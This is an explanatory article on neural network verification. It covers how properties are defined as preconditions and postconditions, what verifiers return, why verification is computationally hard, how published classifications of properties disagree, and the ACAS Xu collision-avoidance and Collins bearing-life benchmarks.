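# Properties that neural networks should satisfy: application-specific safety properties and general desirable properties

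## What does it mean for a neural network to have a property?

A property of a neural network is a precise statement about the network's behaviour that is either true or false of that network. Nearly all the properties in use require that, for every input that meets one condition, the output meets another. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never advise "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is flying straight at the plane it advises, and an image classifier should not change its label because a few pixels became brighter. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove such statements mathematically or find an input that refutes them. They borrowed their methods from the verification of ordinary programs. The field is young, and its annual tool competition, VNN-COMP, began only in 2020, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition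 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### The network as a function

For verification, a trained network is a mathematical function. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes it as f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is entered as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Training sets the constants inside the function. They stay fixed afterwards, so the same input always gives the same output.

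A neural network is built from units that multiply their inputs by constants, add the results and one more constant, and pass the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Albarghouthi's smallest example is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). At x = 3 it gives 7. At x = −2 the sum is −3, so the ReLU is off and the output is 0. The function has two linear pieces, which meet at x = −0.5. Larger networks arrange many such units in layers, each layer feeding the next, and they too compute a linear formula once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off.

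A classifier outputs a number, or score, for each class, and its prediction is the class with the largest score. If the scores for classes 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction is class 1. Similarly, "the network labels this picture a cat" means that the cat score is larger than the score for every other class. These inequalities between numbers can be proved mathematically, but they don't establish that the picture really shows a cat.

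### Why nobody can write the full specification

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program of his computed the factorial function. He could do so because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. Albarghouthi calls this standard functional correctness, meaning that the program faithfully implements some mathematical function. No such definition exists for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi. Mangal, Nori and Orso say in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks exactly when a logical specification is unavailable and they have only a collection of inputs with their outputs. To require a classifier to be right on every input, one would have to supply the rule that training is supposed to find, an obstacle that Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification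 with PyRAT*.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a definition of "there is a pedestrian in this image" would have to allow for distance, orientation, occlusion and the variety of human shapes and poses. It accepts that a complete specification of a pedestrian detector is out of reach.

The networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are exceptions. They approximate a large existing table of advice, so they have a full specification. Lemesle and colleagues state it as the requirement that, on every input, the network's decision must lie within the table's decision. Few networks are built to approximate an existing table.

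Everywhere else, verification relies on partial specifications, which state conditions that are necessary for correctness but may not be sufficient. One example that Devanbu and colleagues mention is a maximum steering angle for a network that steers a car. A network that exceeds the limit is faulty, but staying within it does not show that the network drives well, since a network that always outputs "straight ahead" would also stay within it. Proving that a network meets a partial specification therefore does not prove that the network is correct, which is easy to forget when a tool prints "verified".

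### Preconditions and postconditions

The standard form of a property is an implication with "for every" in front of it:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

The precondition P selects the inputs that the property covers, and the postcondition Q states what the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. A specification consists of one or more properties in a formal language. Many authors, including Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the postcondition as Q(f(x)), so it depends only on the output. This is enough for most current tools, but some postconditions need the input as well. For example, Albarghouthi describes a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum from its present state. A sensible requirement is that the predicted state has no more energy than the present one,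 and checking this requires both states.

The small network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) can illustrate both a true and a false property. For the true one, let the precondition be that x lies between 0 and 1, and the postcondition that the output is at least 1. For any such x, 2x is at least 0, so 2x + 1 is at least 1. Because that sum is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the property holds. This argument proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the interval without testing any of them.

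If we keep the precondition but change the postcondition to "the output is at most 2", the property is false, because x = 0.75 meets the precondition and the network returns 2.5. One such input, called a counterexample, is enough to make the property false, even though every x from 0 to 0.5 satisfies the postcondition. Someone who tested only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would have seen four passes.

Narrowing the precondition to inputs from 0 to 0.5, or loosening the postcondition to "at most 3", makes the false property true without changing the network. Either change weakens the property. The property that held, "at least 1", becomes false if its precondition is widened to include x = −1, where the output is 0. A proof covers only the inputs that the precondition admits, so anyone reading the result needs to read the precondition too.

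### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a tool that takes a network and a property and tries to prove that the network has the property or to find a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how verifiers search for an input x that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If the verifier finds such an input, it returns it as a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property is true.

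Often a verifier can neither prove nor disprove a property, because it runs out of time or its method is too coarse. Many verifiers compute a range that certainly contains every possible output instead of calculating the outputs exactly. This is fast, but the range can be wider than the true one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one unit compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ range from −2 to 2, and so does their sum, which equals 2x₁. A method that keeps only the two separate ranges loses the information that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, so it computes a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. If the property is that the sum stays below 3, the method has to return "unknown" even though the property is true.

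A verifier of this sort is incomplete but still sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. When the coarse method is inconclusive, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one again, and with enough time it reaches a definite answer.

An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, but to accept a claim that no counterexample exists, they must trust the tool or repeat much of its work. The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this difference. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that claims a violation, and the organisers run the network on the input it submits. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Because computers round numbers, running the network can still leave borderline cases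 uncertain. From 2026, the organisers require the submitted input to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

### Proofs and test scores

People usually judge a network by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on a finite set of examples not used in training. A test checks individual inputs, while a proof covers every input in the stated region, most of which appear in no data set. A network with high accuracy can still fail on a great many of these inputs. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that networks often lack the properties their developers want after ordinary training, and that attackers can fool even the most accurate ones. Test accuracy is still needed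 alongside proofs because it measures how well a cat classifier recognizes cats, which no proof can establish.

Some researchers doubt that a property should have to hold for every input. Mangal and colleagues argue that correctness properties of networks should be probabilistic. They reason that training is a random process, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly over its entire input space, and that it may be reasonable to accept a network that misbehaves only on inputs that almost never occur. They propose estimating how often a property fails under the distribution of inputs that the network will receive. Their argument is reasonable for a sensor in a natural environment, but weaker where an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker will search for the rare inputs that cause failures. The estimate also depends on a distribution that, as they admit, is typically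 unknown and has to be derived from the available data. Most verifiers still handle properties that must hold for every input.

### The price of a proof

For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether a property has a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but leads to an output that violates the postcondition, when that violation is expressed as linear conditions on the output. Roughly, NP-complete means that a solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

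The cause is that each ReLU can be on or off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced one of the first practical verifiers in *Reluplex*, explain that a straightforward encoding splits the problem for a network with n ReLUs into as many as 2ⁿ sub-problems, one for each on-off pattern. Each sub-problem is linear, so standard methods solve it quickly, but there are too many to solve. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ sub-problems, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

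Katz and colleagues also gave a proof of NP-completeness, but it had gaps. To show that solutions can be checked quickly, they proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this by guessing the on-off pattern of the ReLUs instead and solving the remaining linear problem. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output number, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

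NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verification can be easier in practice. Katz and colleagues found in their experiments that their tool could ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even with a full specification of the function a network should compute, deciding whether a ReLU network of three or more layers computes it is also intractable in general.

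### Whose property is it?

How hard a property is to check computationally is a poor guide to what the property is about. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking whether a risk score can fall when a risk factor rises is computationally as hard as checking robustness, but notes that the two specifications have different meanings. It is more useful to classify properties by where their content comes from.

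An application-specific property comes from the network's task. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that steers a robot and must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle on that side. This requirement makes sense only for something that moves among obstacles. A general property is one that researchers propose as desirable for networks whatever their task. The main example is robustness, which requires that a small change to the input change the output only a little or not at all. Robustness can at least be stated for networks that handle pictures, sound recordings or sensor readings, since all of these can change slightly. A verifier can treat both kinds of property the same way. Katz and colleagues used one tool on the ACAS Xu networks to prove rules about when the system may advise "clear of conflict" and robustness around certain inputs.

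This difference determines who has to write the property. The robot's rule has to come from someone who knows the robot, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that the nine original ACAS Xu rules came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Albarghouthi thinks even a domain expert may miss corner cases, and he agrees with those who hold that specifying properties is harder than verifying them. Robustness requires much less domain knowledge, and a researcher who knows nothing about aviation can write down its general form.

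Whether a property is general or application-specific also determines whether it can be reused for other networks. Devanbu and colleagues compare this with ordinary software. Following a null pointer, a reference to nothing, is a fault in any program, so the rule against it had to be formulated only once, and tools can now apply it to any program. Rules about what a particular program should do are specific to that program, and its developers must write them before verification can start. In 2020 the workshop's participants wanted an equivalent of the null-pointer rule for neural networks and thought it had yet to be found. Robustness is the nearest candidate. Albarghouthi gives two reasons why it is the most-studied property: it is general, and networks are notoriously fragile. Unlike the null-pointer rule, though, it requires someone to choose the inputs and say how small a "small change"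 is.

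## How are the properties of neural networks classified?

One way to classify properties is by whether they come from a network's task or suit networks in general. Researchers have published at least half a dozen classifications, and the same property can fall under a different heading in each. They also use the word "hyperproperty" in two senses, so even a simple property can be a hyperproperty in one sense but not the other.

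### Three properties of one network

In a joint study of formal methods, Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used as their test case a Collins network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimates are used for maintenance on the ground. The network returns a number instead of a class, so its properties have to limit how large the number may be or how much it may change.

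Collins also offered three versions of the network, in different sizes, as a benchmark for the VNN-COMP competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of property for them, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still uses the same three. Robustness properties let between 2 and 16 of the numbers in a single input vary by 5% to 40%, and require the estimate to stay close to its original value. Monotonicity properties shift a single input in one direction by 5% to 20%. If-then properties require the estimate to lie in a certain range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges, and the width of the ranges affects how difficult the properties are.

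*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) applies monotonicity to the sequence of values that one condition indicator, a measurement that tracks wear, takes within a time window. This differs slightly from the more obvious rule for a bearing, that a measurement showing more wear never lengthens the estimated life. Both versions require knowing whether a rise or a fall in the measurement means more wear.

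### Lists sorted by meaning

The longest published list comes from Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. Five of its categories describe how a network's outputs should depend on its inputs:

- robustness
- input-output relations, meaning any pair of precondition and postcondition
- semantic invariance, where the output must not change when, say, a car in the picture moves or grows
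- monotonicity
- fairness

System-level specifications describe the whole product, such as a car that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Temporal specifications are for networks with memory, whose behaviour unfolds over time. Distributional assumptions state which inputs the network will receive and how often. Coverage criteria state when a network has been tested enough. The last category covers the training algorithm.

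Seshia and colleagues warn that these categories are not strict partitions. The categories overlap because they are based on different criteria. "Monotonicity" describes a relation between inputs and outputs, while "system-level" refers to what is being examined. "Input-output relation" refers to a form of statement, and robustness around a given input can also be written in that form. A distributional assumption is a condition under which some other guarantee holds, rather than a requirement on the network.

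Albarghouthi sorts properties into only three classes: robustness, safety and consistency. Safety means that the program never reaches a bad state, and what counts as bad depends on the task. For a robot that works among people, exceeding a speed limit is bad. Consistency means that the network respects basic facts about the world. For example, a network that describes pictures should not report that object A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. Albarghouthi later also specifies monotonicity and the equivalence of two networks, neither of which obviously belongs to any of the three classes. One monotonicity rule, that surgical risk does not fall with age, could count as consistency, but only because it reflects a fact about patients.

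More recently, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) listed safety, robustness and fairness. It defines predictions as safe if they violate no previously given specification. Taken literally, this includes robustness and fairness, since both can be written as specifications. But its example is the set of rules for the ACAS Xu networks, so it probably uses "safety" in Albarghouthi's sense.

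Aviation engineers classify properties by where the inputs lie. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sets out three concerns from a planned industry standard. Generalisation covers new inputs that fall between the training examples, stability covers small disturbances around the training examples, and robustness covers inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the designers intend the system. Aviation engineers therefore use "stability" for what verification researchers call local robustness. Both terms are used for the Collins benchmark. The competition reports list "robustness and monotonicity", whereas Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, present the same application with "stability and monotonicity".

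### Single runs and sets of runs

Seshia and colleagues give a second classification, which has precise definitions. For a network without memory, one run consists of an input x and the output f(x), and they call this pair a trace. Let T(f) be the set of all traces of the network f.

A trace property is a set S of acceptable traces. A network f has the property if its set of traces, T(f), is contained in S (T(f) ⊆ S). One can therefore judge each run separately.

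A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable trace sets. A network f has the property if its trace set T(f) is in H. Every trace property can be written this way by letting H be the set of all subsets of S. Seshia and colleagues, who take the term from a 2010 paper by Clarkson and Schneider, use it only for properties that are not trace properties. To find a violation of one of these, we have to look at two or more runs together.

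Monotonicity shows why the second definition is needed. Suppose that a network is monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output, exactly when all its traces are in some set S of acceptable traces. For any pair of numbers (x, y), a network that returns y on every input is monotone and has (x, y) as a trace, so S must contain (x, y). S therefore contains every pair, and every network counts as monotone, even one that returns 3 at input 1 and 1 at input 2. This is a contradiction, so no such S exists. The same argument works for robustness over all inputs, because a constant network is perfectly robust.

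Monotonicity, semantic invariance and robustness over all inputs are two-safety properties, meaning that two runs of the network are enough to show a violation. Seshia and colleagues note that in theory these are not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties. This is because we can treat two copies of the network as one network with twice the inputs, so that a pair of runs becomes a single run. Verification can still require much more computation. For example, doubling an ACAS Xu network squares the number of on-off patterns in the worst case.

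Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any fixed number of runs. For example, demographic parity, a fairness condition, requires the probability of a given decision to be the same whatever the value of a sensitive attribute such as sex. No fixed number of individual decisions can prove that these probabilities differ. Seshia and colleagues classify fairness and average robustness over the inputs as probabilistic hyperproperties.

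They treat robustness around one fixed input as a trace property, which is correct if the property specifies the required output in advance. For "every picture within ε of this one gets the label dog", S contains every trace whose picture is more than ε away or whose label is dog. But Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness around an input c by requiring f(x) to stay close to f(c), the network's own output at c, so the acceptable outputs depend on the network. Every constant network satisfies this definition, so by the argument above no single S can express it, and strictly speaking it is a hyperproperty.

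In practice the difference is small, because one can run the network once at c and write the result into the postcondition as a constant. Each further run can then be checked on its own. The same applies to the Collins monotonicity properties, which also start from a given point.

### "Hyper" in another sense

Cordeiro and colleagues divide properties into three categories. Geometric properties depend only on the shape of the data. They include robustness around a given input and local equivalence, which requires two networks to give similar outputs on the same input. Domain-specific properties depend on what the data mean, and usually set permitted ranges for inputs and outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues place "hyper-properties" between these two categories and define them as properties that require guarantees for any input, not only for inputs close to the data.

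Cordeiro and colleagues define a hyperproperty by how many inputs it covers, while Seshia and colleagues define it by how many runs it compares, so they can classify the same property differently. For example, the network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) satisfies the requirement that the output is never negative on any input. This requirement is a hyperproperty under Cordeiro and colleagues' definition because it covers every input, but a trace property under Seshia and colleagues' definition because each run can be checked alone. The requirement that any two pictures within ε of a given photograph receive nearly the same scores is a hyperproperty to Seshia and colleagues because it compares two runs, but geometric to Cordeiro and colleagues because it covers only inputs close to the data.

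The mismatch is easy to overlook because the usual examples cover every input and also compare two outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues mention robustness and equivalence over all inputs, and their slides from May 2025 add monotonicity. The meaning also seems to shift within their paper, where they write that hyperproperties need special tooling in VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving properties to verifiers. This is true of properties that compare runs, because the first version of the language could not express several applications of one network, as Ladner and colleagues report. But a rule about single runs needs only one application, even if it covers all inputs. It is clearer to call a guarantee over all inputs global and to keep "hyperproperty" for comparisons between runs.

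The entries below place the three Collins properties under each classification. Only some entries come directly from the sources; the others apply the sources' definitions.

| Classification | Robustness | Monotonicity | If-then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues, by meaning | robustness | monotonicity | input-output relation |
| Seshia and colleagues, by traces | trace property, once the output at the given point is known | trace property, once the output at the given point is known | trace property |
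| Albarghouthi | robustness | consistency, loosely | safety or consistency |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | geometric | domain-specific or hyper-property | domain-specific |
| Dolcetti and colleagues | robustness | safety, loosely | safety |
| Cofer and EASA | stability | intended behaviour | intended behaviour |

The robustness column is easy to fill in, except for the aviation terms. Monotonicity is the hardest to classify. The slides list it as a hyper-property, which must hold for any inputs, but Collins checks it only around given points. "Domain-specific" fits better because the direction of the monotonicity comes from knowledge about wear. The classification of an if-then property depends on the purpose of its range. If an estimate above the range would leave a worn bearing in service, the property is a safety property in Albarghouthi's sense. If the range only reflects how bearings normally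 age, the property is closer to consistency. The aviation entries follow EASA's division of its verification work into stability, robustness and intended behaviour. A rule about how the estimate should respond to wear best fits intended behaviour.

### Local, global and in between

A local property covers a region around one given input, and a global property covers the whole input space. The Collins robustness and monotonicity properties are local. The if-then properties are neither local nor global, because they cover a region defined by ranges, with no particular input at its centre. Most of the ACAS Xu rules are like this too. One of them applies whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, which is a large region but far from the whole input space.

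Engineers can also check local properties when they want a global one. Kirov and colleagues reduced the verification of global properties to a set of local properties, one for each point of the test data, which they regard as representative. Their tool's proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of those points. Whether the global property follows depends on how well these neighbourhoods represent the rest of the input space, and Kirov and colleagues left empirical evidence and a mathematical bound on the error to future work. Claiming that a network "is monotone" based on this method would therefore go beyond the proof.

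*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses "global" in yet another sense. It examines two networks, one that estimates the remaining life of a turbine and one that estimates the charge of a battery. It calls robustness global when it concerns 100 consecutive time steps, and reports the result as a percentage that summarises 100 local checks along one stretch of data. This gives much more information about the network than a single check, but it doesn't cover all inputs.

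A global property can be too strong. Albarghouthi considers replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster one and requiring the two to agree on every possible input. Most combinations of pixels are noise whose labels don't matter, and the requirement is very unlikely to hold. He suggests the weaker requirement that the networks agree on slightly brighter or darker variants of a finite set of real images. This property still covers infinitely many inputs, all of them close to images in that set.

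### Four separate questions

The classifications disagree mainly because each combines answers to several questions. It is better to ask four questions separately:

- **Where does the content come from?** It may come from the application or be general.
- **Which inputs does it cover?** They may lie around one point, in a described region, or anywhere in the input space.
- **How many runs does it compare?** If the answer is two, a counterexample is a pair of inputs, and the verifier has to handle two copies of the network.
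- **What does it constrain?** If it constrains a whole system, the network alone is not enough to decide whether it is true.

Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a similar scheme with four dimensions: system or component, trace property or hyperproperty, Boolean or quantitative, and purpose, such as robustness, safety or fairness. He mentions local and global only as varieties of robustness, although the distinction also applies to monotonicity and equivalence. The four questions above leave out whether a property is Boolean or quantitative. In his example, a controller balances a pole on a cart and earns one point of reward for each step in which the pole stays upright. The total reward is quantitative, but setting a threshold, such as 200 points in every run, turns it into a Boolean property. A number is easier to optimise during training than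 a true-or-false result, but a verifier needs the threshold.

The table applies the four questions to eleven properties.

| Property | Content | Inputs covered | Runs compared | Constrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Collins estimate barely moves when the readings change slightly | general | around one point | one, plus a known output | network |
| Similar inputs always give similar outputs | general | all | two | network |
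| The Collins estimate responds in the right direction to shifted readings | mixed | around one point | one, plus a known output | network |
| A higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal | mixed | all | two | network |
| The Collins estimate lies in a set range when the readings do | application | a region | one | network |
| ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft approaches head-on | application | a region | one | network |
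| A predicted pendulum state has no more energy than the present one | application | all | one | network |
| A car detector gives the same answer when the car moves within the picture | application | all pictures that differ in this way | two | network |
| A smaller classifier always agrees with the one it replaces | general | all | two, one from each network | two networks |
| Loan approval is equally likely for men and women | mixed | a population | many | network |
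| A car with automatic braking keeps a minimum distance while it moves | application | all situations in the model of the road | one, of the whole car | system |

Several of these placements are open to dispute, starting with "mixed". Kirov and Rollini call stability and monotonicity non-functional requirements, a software engineering term for requirements on how well a program works rather than what it computes. That would make monotonicity a general property, like robustness. Monotonicity has the same form for loans and bearings, but someone must still choose which input to raise and whether the output should then rise or fall. With the wrong direction, the property would require the network to make a mistake. Fairness likewise requires someone to choose the sensitive attribute. The placement of the pendulum rule is less open to dispute. Conservation of energy holds everywhere, but the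 rule makes sense only for a network that predicts a pendulum's motion, so "application" seems right.

The number of runs a property involves depends on what we count as the system being run. During one drive, an automatic braking system processes many camera pictures, and its network runs once for each. The minimum distance is a trace property of the car, although a single trace contains thousands of runs of the network. Albarghouthi gives a similar example of a network that tracks footballers on video, which should not place a player on the right of the pitch in one frame and on the left in the next. This property compares two runs if the network processes one frame at a time, but involves only one run if the network takes the whole video as input. Likewise, if we join the old and new classifiers into one network with two outputs, their agreement becomes a property of single runs.

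Properties can also constrain things other than the network or the system. Seshia and colleagues include specifications on learning algorithms, and cite researchers who used a theorem prover to find errors in machine learning software. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest verifying that developers did not train a generative model on copyrighted material. Neither kind of property can be checked from the function f alone. For example, two developers could produce identical networks when only one of them had permission to use the data.

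## What do application-specific safety properties say?

The best-known application-specific safety properties concern the ACAS Xu networks, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. These properties specify when an unmanned aircraft must turn, in which direction, and when it can keep its course.

### Replacing a table of advice with 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision warning system called TCAS, which engineers developed in response to mid-air collisions. A newer system, ACAS X, gives advice computed in advance by optimisation. Its designers treat an encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of decisions based on imperfect sensor readings, and choose the advice that best reduces the risk of collision without needless alerts. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises only on left or right turns.

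For ACAS Xu, the optimisation produced a table that needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, and Katz and colleagues report concern about fitting it into hardware certified for aircraft. Developers therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table. They later replaced that network with 45 networks, which give answers faster and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Because a network varies continuously between the table's entries, it can sometimes outperform the table, but it is also harder to check. Earlier certification work ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faults at inputs that were not tested.

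The system works with seven measurements, two of which select the network. One is the previous advice, which has five possible values. The other is the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Five times nine gives 45 networks. Each network takes the remaining five measurements as its inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
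- the direction of the intruder as seen from one's own heading, in radians, where positive angles are to the left
- the intruder's heading relative to one's own, in radians, where 0 means the same direction and π or −π the opposite one
- one's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The advice is the output with the lowest score, whereas an ordinary classifier picks the highest. The property "the score for clear of conflict is not minimal" therefore means that the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

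### The ten properties

The table lists the properties that Katz and colleagues checked, with their results from 2017. "Violated" means that their tool, Reluplex, found a counterexample, and "timed out" means that it reached no answer.

| Property | Networks | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 45 | intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and slow, own aircraft fast | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
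| 2 | 36 | as in property 1, after advice to turn | "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | 42 | intruder straight ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft | not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved |
| 4 | 42 | intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but more slowly | not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved |
| 5 | 1 | intruder near and approaching from the left | "strong right" | proved |
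| 6 | 1 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away and well off the nose | "clear of conflict" | proved |
| 7 | 1 | any position and speed, 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | no strong turn | timed out |
| 8 | 1 | intruder behind and to the right, 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation, after "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated |
| 9 | 1 | slow intruder ahead and slightly to the right, after "weak right" | "strong left" | proved |
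| 10 | 1 | intruder at least 36,000 feet away on the left | "clear of conflict" | proved |

In numbers, the precondition of property 3 is

1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, intruder's heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960.

The intruder is therefore within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite one's own. Both aircraft are flying at more than 650 miles per hour. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. They probably did so because "clear of conflict" can be the right advice in those cases, even when the aircraft are head-on, if they will pass at different heights.

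Property 5 applies to the network used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and no time is left until loss of vertical separation. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction at up to 400 feet per second. The aircraft's own speed is 100 to 400 feet per second. The output must be "strong right". This postcondition is much stricter than that of property 3, which rules out only one of the five outputs. A network that always output "weak left" in a head-on encounter would satisfy property 3.

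Each property states something a designer of such a system would know. Property 5 requires turning away from the threat, and property 4 is based on the fact that an aircraft flying away can still be a danger if one's own aircraft is catching up with it. Property 9 requires an aircraft that is already turning gently to the right to reverse into a strong left turn because of an intruder on its right. When nothing is urgent, property 8 requires the system not to switch to a different turn. Properties 6, 7 and 10 guard against needless alerts, because every unnecessary manoeuvre disrupts a flight.

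### Who wrote them

Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties and credit them to the system's engineers. Nine appears to be a mistake, since the original paper defines ten and Ladner and colleagues also count ten. The original paper does not say who wrote the properties, but the engineers' involvement is plausible because two of the paper's authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the advice tables into a network.

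The people who wrote the properties had reasons for the general form, but the reasons for some of the numbers aren't obvious. Katz and colleagues do not explain why property 1 starts at 55,947.691 feet or why its score limit is 1,500. Keeping the "clear of conflict" score within that limit also doesn't guarantee that the network will advise "clear of conflict". It could score 1,400, and the network could still advise a turn that scores 1,300.

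The short English descriptions can also be broader than the formulas. Katz and colleagues describe property 6 as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC", where COC stands for "clear of conflict". The formula applies to a single network and covers only intruders that are at least 40 degrees from straight ahead and whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of one's own. It does not cover an equally distant intruder crossing from the side.

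### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. Reluplex proved that the property held for 130 of them, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. Checking property 3 on all 42 networks took a little under eight hours, while checking property 6 on one network took about 50 hours. Reluplex timed out on property 7, the only one of the ten that covers its network's entire input range.

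These times are out of date. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) reported in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, and VNN-COMP now allows tools only 116 seconds per question. The 2017 proofs could also be affected by rounding errors, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

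The two properties with counterexamples failed for different reasons. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, all for situations in which the system had previously advised a turn. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. Property 8 failed because of an error in the network, whose advice at the counterexample disagreed with the table it was supposed to approximate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

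A verifier returns the same kind of answer in both cases, so deciding whether to change the network or the property takes someone who knows what the advice should have been. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) overstates the danger when it describes violations of the ten properties as events that cause collisions. A violation of property 7 would be an unnecessary sharp turn, and the violations of property 2 turned out to be tolerable. The paper's proposal, like that of Mangal and colleagues, is to estimate how often a property fails, which would help in judging such cases. For property 8, the estimate would show whether the counterexample is an isolated point or part of a large faulty region, which a verifier's single counterexample cannot show.

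### Physical limits in a power grid

The ACAS Xu networks choose among five options. Other networks predict quantities, and their properties typically limit how far a prediction may stray. One VNN-COMP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, comes from electricity supply. Grid operators must find generator settings that meet demand without overloading any part of the grid. This optimisation problem, AC optimal power flow, takes time to solve, but a network can learn to predict the solution from the load, the power that consumers draw.

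A predicted solution is of little use if the grid cannot carry it out. The benchmark therefore checks four types of constraint:

- **Power balance:** the net power at each node of the grid equals the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it.
- **Thermal limits:** the flow on each line stays between its minimum and maximum.
- **Generation bounds:** each generator's output stays within its range.
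- **Voltage bounds:** each voltage stays within its range.

The precondition allows small changes around a load for which a workable solution is known to exist. The postcondition requires the worst constraint violation to stay below a threshold, because power balance is an equation and a network that approximates solutions will rarely satisfy it exactly.

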